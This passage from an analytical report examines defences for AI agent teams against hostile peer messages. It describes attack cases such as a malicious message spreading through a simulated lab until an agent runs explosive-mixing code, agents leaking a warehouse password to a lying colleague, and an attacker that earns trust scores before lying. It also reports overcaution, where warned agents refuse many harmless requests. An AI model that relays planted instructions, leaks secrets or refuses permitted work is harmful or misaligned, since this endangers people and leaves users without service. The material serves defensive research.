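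None of these experiments varied all the features independently. Even adding two conditions to the malware experiment would help a lot. In one, a person would send the bare command to the agent whose job is to serve callers. In the other, the calling agent would forward the whole poisoned text.

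## Whether agents can resist hostile peers and still cooperate

A defence against hostile peers can make agents more suspicious or better at telling hostile messages from honest ones. Either change reduces successful attacks, so a test that contains only attacks can't distinguish between them. The few studies that also measure cooperation suggest that warning agents mostly makes them more suspicious. In one small test on older models, showing agents an example of an attack worked better.

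### More suspicion or better discrimination

The measure $d'$, which Basta and colleagues used for disputed answers, also works for messages from peers:

$$d' = z(\text{share of honest messages accepted}) - z(\text{share of hostile messages accepted})$$

Here $z$ is the same bell-curve conversion as before. The table gives three invented agents.

| Agent | Honest messages accepted | Hostile messages accepted | $d'$ |
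|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 80% | 0.8 |
| Warned to be careful | 70% | 39% | 0.8 |
| Better at telling them apart | 93% | 20% | 2.3 |

For the original agent, $z$ is 1.64 for honest messages and 0.84 for hostile ones, a difference of 0.80. After the warning, the values are 0.52 and −0.28, and the difference is still 0.80. The warning halved the number of successful attacks, but the agent now rejects 30% of honest messages instead of 5%. It has become more suspicious of all messages without getting better at telling hostile ones from honest ones. The third agent stops more attacks than the warned one and rejects far fewer honest messages.

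The warning could still be worthwhile if attacks do enough damage. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 messages are hostile. The warning then prevents about 4 attacks and adds about 250 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if an attack does more than 60 times as much harm as a false alarm. The third agent, which is better at telling hostile messages from harmless ones, prevents 6 attacks and adds 20 false alarms, which is worthwhile if an attack does more than about 3 times as much harm.

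$d'$ depends on how much context the agent receives as well as on the model, so a low $d'$ doesn't always reflect a flaw in the model. Forwarding a message's source along with its content could raise $d'$ without changing the model.

Experiments with user requests suggest that system prompts mainly change a model's threshold for refusing, rather than its ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, sent both kinds of request to 13 models under prompts with eight different priorities, such as answering directly, refusing harm or asking for clarification. Discrimination, measured by $d'$, varied greatly between models but little between prompts. The average $d'$ was highest under prompts that favoured answering, at 2.46, compared with 2.25 under prompts that asked for evidence.

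The threshold for refusing moved more consistently. All 13 models refused more readily under prompts that emphasised refusal than under prompts that emphasised answering. For a model with a $d'$ of 2.4, the average shift would raise refusals of unsafe requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of safe ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed prompts also made models refuse more readily, but didn't reliably improve their ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. The three strongest models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, received only 28 to 30 requests each, so the evidence comes mostly from the ten open-weight models.

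Basta and colleagues' instruction to recheck disputed answers had much the same effect. It improved discrimination only in Llama 3.3 70B, and that improvement may be partly an artefact. Both of Llama's rates were close to 100% before the instruction, and $d'$ is unreliable in that range.

### Warnings and false memories in a simulated laboratory

Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, compared defences in a team of agents and measured their effects on both attacks and cooperation. Seven agents ran a simulated chemistry laboratory. Atlas managed the project, and Deng was the engineer for the laboratory's robot. To see whether a malicious message would spread, the researchers sent it to one of the other five agents once the team had started work. The message was designed to make the laboratory mix an explosive, and the attack succeeded if any agent ran code that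 told the robot to do so.

They tested four defences, applying each one to all seven agents:

- **Passive instructions** in the system prompt told agents to beware of suspicious messages.
- **Active instructions** also told them to work against the spread of such messages.
- **A passive vaccine** was a false memory in which the agent had received a malicious request and refused it.
- **An active vaccine** was a false memory in which the agent had refused and also warned its colleagues.

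The false memories involved quite different attacks, such as a request to send the laboratory's microscope to a particular address.

In a separate experiment, Peigné and colleagues gave agents six harmless but unusual requests and recorded how often they complied. The table shows averages across OpenAI models from 2024. The rough $d'$ in the last column uses the share of simulations that ended in an explosion in place of the share of hostile messages accepted.

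| Defence | Simulations without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted | Rough $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.7% | 87.1% | 1.9 |
| Passive instructions | 87.2% | 52.3% | 1.2 |
| Active instructions | 87.8% | 60.7% | 1.4 |
| Passive vaccine | 83.3% | 87.5% | 2.1 |
| Active vaccine | 90.0% | 87.6% | 2.4 |

The instructions prevented nearly half of the explosions, but agents then refused 39% to 48% of the harmless requests, up from 13%. The agents seem to have become worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, which a lower threshold for refusing would not explain by itself. The active vaccine prevented more than half of the explosions without measurably reducing cooperation, so it probably made agents better at telling the two apart.

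These $d'$ values can indicate only a direction, because an explosion depends on the whole team while accepting a harmless request depends on one agent. Allowing for this makes the instructions look even worse. Suppose three agents in a row had to comply for the attack to succeed. If passive instructions had made each agent as reluctant to follow the attack as to follow a harmless request, explosions would have fallen from 23% to about 5%, but they fell only to 13%. This comparison is rough because the real teams could pass a message along several routes.

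The averages combine models with very different results. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o had no explosions in 36 simulations with either passive instructions or the passive vaccine, but it accepted only 26% of harmless requests with the instructions, compared with 92% with the vaccine. With passive instructions, GPT-3.5's explosions rose from 14% to 28% of simulations, and its acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 80%. GPT-4o mini had explosions in half of its simulations with or without the passive vaccine, but the active vaccine reduced them to 14%.

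The defences also reduced the spread of the attack before it reached the robot. The largest improvement was with GPT-4 Turbo, where passive instructions cut the number of messages from compromised agents by 2.8. In one simulation with the active vaccine, the first agent obeyed the malicious message and tried to pass it on, but the recipients became suspicious and warned the rest of the team.

A single example may help because an agent can compare new messages with it, whereas a general warning gives the agent a reason to doubt anything unusual. Peigné and colleagues did not test this explanation. Their test of harmless requests may also understate how much vaccines reduce cooperation. In the attack simulations, agents had the vaccine from the start, but in the test of harmless requests, the researchers added it to agents that were already working, where it may have had less effect. They also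 didn't measure how often vaccinated agents sent false warnings to other agents. A false warning can do considerable harm if it draws in dozens of other agents, as the accusation on Microsoft's platform did.

### Stating a level of trust in the prompt

A developer can also tell an agent how far to trust a particular peer. *The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* tested this in 19 scenarios. In each, one agent held sensitive information or authority, such as the password to a warehouse, and another agent wanted something that depended on it. The researchers set trust to low, default or high. The low-trust prompts included a sentence such as "You don't trust Jay at all", and the high-trust prompts replaced it with "You trust Jay very much".

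The main measure was the over-exposure rate, the share of conversations in which the first agent gave away more than the task required. A second measure, authorisation drift, is the variance of that rate across the three levels of trust:

$$\text{drift} = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{\tau} \left(\text{rate}_\tau - \overline{\text{rate}}\right)^2$$

Here $\tau$ is the level of trust and the bar marks the average. A drift of 0 would mean trust made no difference. The table shows the results in AgentScope, one of three software frameworks the researchers used to connect the agents.

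| Model | Low trust | Default | High trust | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 5% | 34% | 41% | 0.024 |
| DeepSeek | 12% | 42% | 50% | 0.027 |
| Qwen | 13% | 37% | 56% | 0.031 |
| Llama 3 8B | 5% | 22% | 71% | 0.078 |

GPT's rate typically differed from its own average by 16 percentage points, and Llama's by 28 (the square root of each model's drift).

In one scenario, an employee falsely claimed that the boss had ordered a change to the warehouse password. None of the four models was deceived at low or default trust. At high trust, Qwen complied in 60% of conversations and Llama in all of them, while GPT and DeepSeek still refused. The lie was the same at each level, so the extra sentence seems to have made Qwen and Llama less likely to reject it. Each combination of scenario, trust level, model and framework had only about four conversations on average, so the percentages for a single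 scenario are imprecise.

Agents that disclose more at high trust aren't necessarily making a mistake, because being told that a colleague is reliable is a reason to tell them more. In another scenario, the warehouse is on fire and an employee needs the password to help save the gold. The strict form of the over-exposure rate counts any release of sensitive information, so even a sensible decision to share the password would count against the agent. The researchers would have had to compare honest and dishonest requests that were otherwise alike to find out whether trust also changed how well agents told them apart.

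The paper's experiment is evidence that stated trust increases disclosure, but not that the agents cooperated better as a result. The paper describes a tradeoff in which higher trust improves task success and increases leaks. However, the success rates it quotes for Llama (5%, 22% and 71%) are identical to Llama's over-exposure rates, and it reports no separate measure of success.

Telling an agent in its prompt how much to trust a peer is also an unreliable way to control what it discloses. DeepSeek still disclosed too much in 12% of conversations in AgentScope, 26% in LangGraph and 38% in AutoGen when the prompt told it not to trust its colleague. Dividing sensitive information among several agents cut Llama's over-exposure at high trust from 71% to 38%, but raised it at low trust from 5% to 15%. The increase was partly due to the strict measure, which counted the extra messages between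 agents as slight exposure.

### Stubborn groups and trust based on a record

Making every agent in a group harder to persuade also makes the group worse at correcting its members' mistakes. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* (Abedini, Mavali and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem with the Friedkin–Johnsen model, which social scientists use to describe how people in a group revise their opinions.

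In the model, each agent's final view is a weighted average of its own starting view and the view of the group. Consider a group in which everyone hears everyone else, and one member is an attacker who never changes its mind. Let $\psi$ be the weight that honest agents give to the group, and let $w$ be the attacker's share of the group's attention. The attacker's weight in the honest agents' final views, $x$, must then satisfy

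$$x = \psi\,[\,w + (1 - w)\,x\,]$$

because the attacker influences each honest agent both directly and through the other honest agents, whose views already include $x$. Solving for $x$ gives

$$x = \frac{\psi w}{1 - \psi(1 - w)}$$

If honest agents keep no attachment to their starting views, $\psi$ and $x$ are both 1, and a single stubborn attacker brings the whole group to its view, however little attention it gets. Real agents keep some attachment. A developer can limit the attacker's influence by strengthening that attachment, or by having honest agents give less attention to the attacker but not to each other.

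| Group | $\psi$ | $w$ | Attacker's weight | Weight of an agent's own starting view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.8 | 20% | 44% | 20% |
| Everyone more stubborn | 0.5 | 20% | 17% | 50% |
| Less attention to the attacker | 0.8 | 5% | 17% | 20% |

The numbers are invented, and the last column leaves out the small part of an agent's view that comes back to it through the group. Both defences weaken the attacker equally, but an honest agent that starts with a wrong answer keeps half of its mistaken view in the stubborn group and only about a fifth in the other group. General stubbornness makes each agent resist good corrections as well as bad ones, much as a lower threshold does. Reducing attention to one peer avoids this, but only if somebody knows which peer to distrust.

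The equations described real agents fairly well. Abedini and colleagues had groups of language models discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report after each round how likely they thought each answer was. The equations accounted for 85% to 98% of the variation in these reports, depending on the language model and the type of question. When the researchers fitted the equations to the first rounds only, they still accounted for 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three.

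One agent in each group was told to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The attack succeeded against an honest agent if that agent started with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. Prompts that made the honest agents more stubborn and more persuasive reduced successful attacks for most models, but not by much for Ministral 3 14B, the smallest. Abedini and colleagues argue from the model and earlier research that such stubbornness makes legitimate agreement harder. How much harder is unknown, because their main experiments count only successful attacks.

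The researchers then tested trust based on each peer's record. The owner of the system asked agents questions with known answers, calculated a trust score for each agent and attached the score to its messages. Recipients had instructions to base their decisions mainly on these scores. In one version, the owner set the scores after ten warm-up questions and never changed them. In another, every agent started with the same score and the owner updated the scores on a random 20% of questions. The researchers also tested an attacker that answered the warm-up questions correctly to earn trust, then began to lie. The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded.

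| Model | No scores | Random updates | Fixed scores | Fixed scores, attacker earns trust | Warm-up and random updates, attacker earns trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 16% | 5% | 46% | 17% |
| Average | 22% | 12% | 7% | 73% | 22% |

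When an attacker lied from the start, fixed scores prevented about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. When the attacker earned trust first, fixed scores were much worse than no scores, because the agents followed the attacker's high score. Random updates repaired most of this damage, but they only brought the attacker's average success rate back to 22%, the same as with no scores. This was a worst case, since the attacker knew which questions were the warm-up.

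Trust scores could improve discrimination, because they give agents information about a peer that its message doesn't contain. Abedini and colleagues don't report how often agents accepted correct arguments under each set of scores, so $d'$ can't be calculated. The instruction to follow high scores may also have moved the threshold, making agents too ready to believe a peer with a good record.

A score applies to an agent as a whole, but an attacker may lie about only one thing. The supplier's agent could give correct dates and prices for a year, earn an excellent score and then send a false account number. Abedini and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could target decisions the graded questions don't cover. Scores might have exposed Microsoft's fake auditors, who had no record, but would have helped less with the relay message, which came from established peers.

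### Trust among agents with the same owner

Trusting other agents by default may seem reasonable if one company owns them all, because the company gives them compatible goals and has no reason to sabotage its own work. Abedini and colleagues distinguish closed systems, in which a single principal can align every agent through shared instructions, from open ones, in which agents have their own interests. If only one message in 100,000 inside a closed system is hostile, then under the threshold rule, checking by default is worthwhile only if missing a hostile message does about 100,000 times as much harm as a check. Few messages are that dangerous, so on this view an agent that readily obeys other agents in the system isn't credulous.

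The argument is sound as long as hostile messages are that rare. But an honest agent can become a source of hostile messages after reading a single compromised input. Peigné and colleagues simulated a laboratory as a closed system of seven agents working toward one goal, and one malicious message still led to an explosion in 23% of simulations without defences. In one case, an agent named Faraday told its colleague Curie to drop everything for an urgent customer order. Curie told Atlas that it was doing so, Atlas told Deng to prepare the robot, and Deng ran the code. Deng's instruction came from its real manager, Atlas, so knowing that they had the same owner would not have protected Deng.

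The rate of hostile messages inside a closed system therefore depends on what its agents read from outside. Suppose an orchestrator bases each decision on reports from five subagents, each of which has read one outside document. If one document in 1,000 contains a planted instruction, and a subagent that reads one passes it on half the time, then about one decision in 400 involves a hostile instruction, even though all six agents are honest. At that rate, checking by default makes sense when missing a hostile instruction does at least about 400 times as much harm as a check. Making a large payment or running a terminal command could meet that condition, but setting a meeting time would not.

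The usual structure of closed systems can also increase the damage. In Abedini and colleagues' group discussions, the attacker succeeded 65% of the time when all communication passed through it, 24% when it was at the edge of the network, and 33% when every agent could talk to every other. An orchestrator often occupies the central position, so its subagents may never hear from anyone who could contradict it. An honest orchestrator that has been misled is probably less dangerous than this attacker, which was instructed never to give up its answer, because an honest agent might correct itself when challenged.

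When two agents share an owner, each has good evidence about the other's aims but weak evidence about where the other's information came from. A payment agent can reasonably trust its orchestrator about dates, priorities and the division of work, and still require independent confirmation of a new account number. Most of the customer-support agents that Basta and colleagues tested never broke a rule like this.
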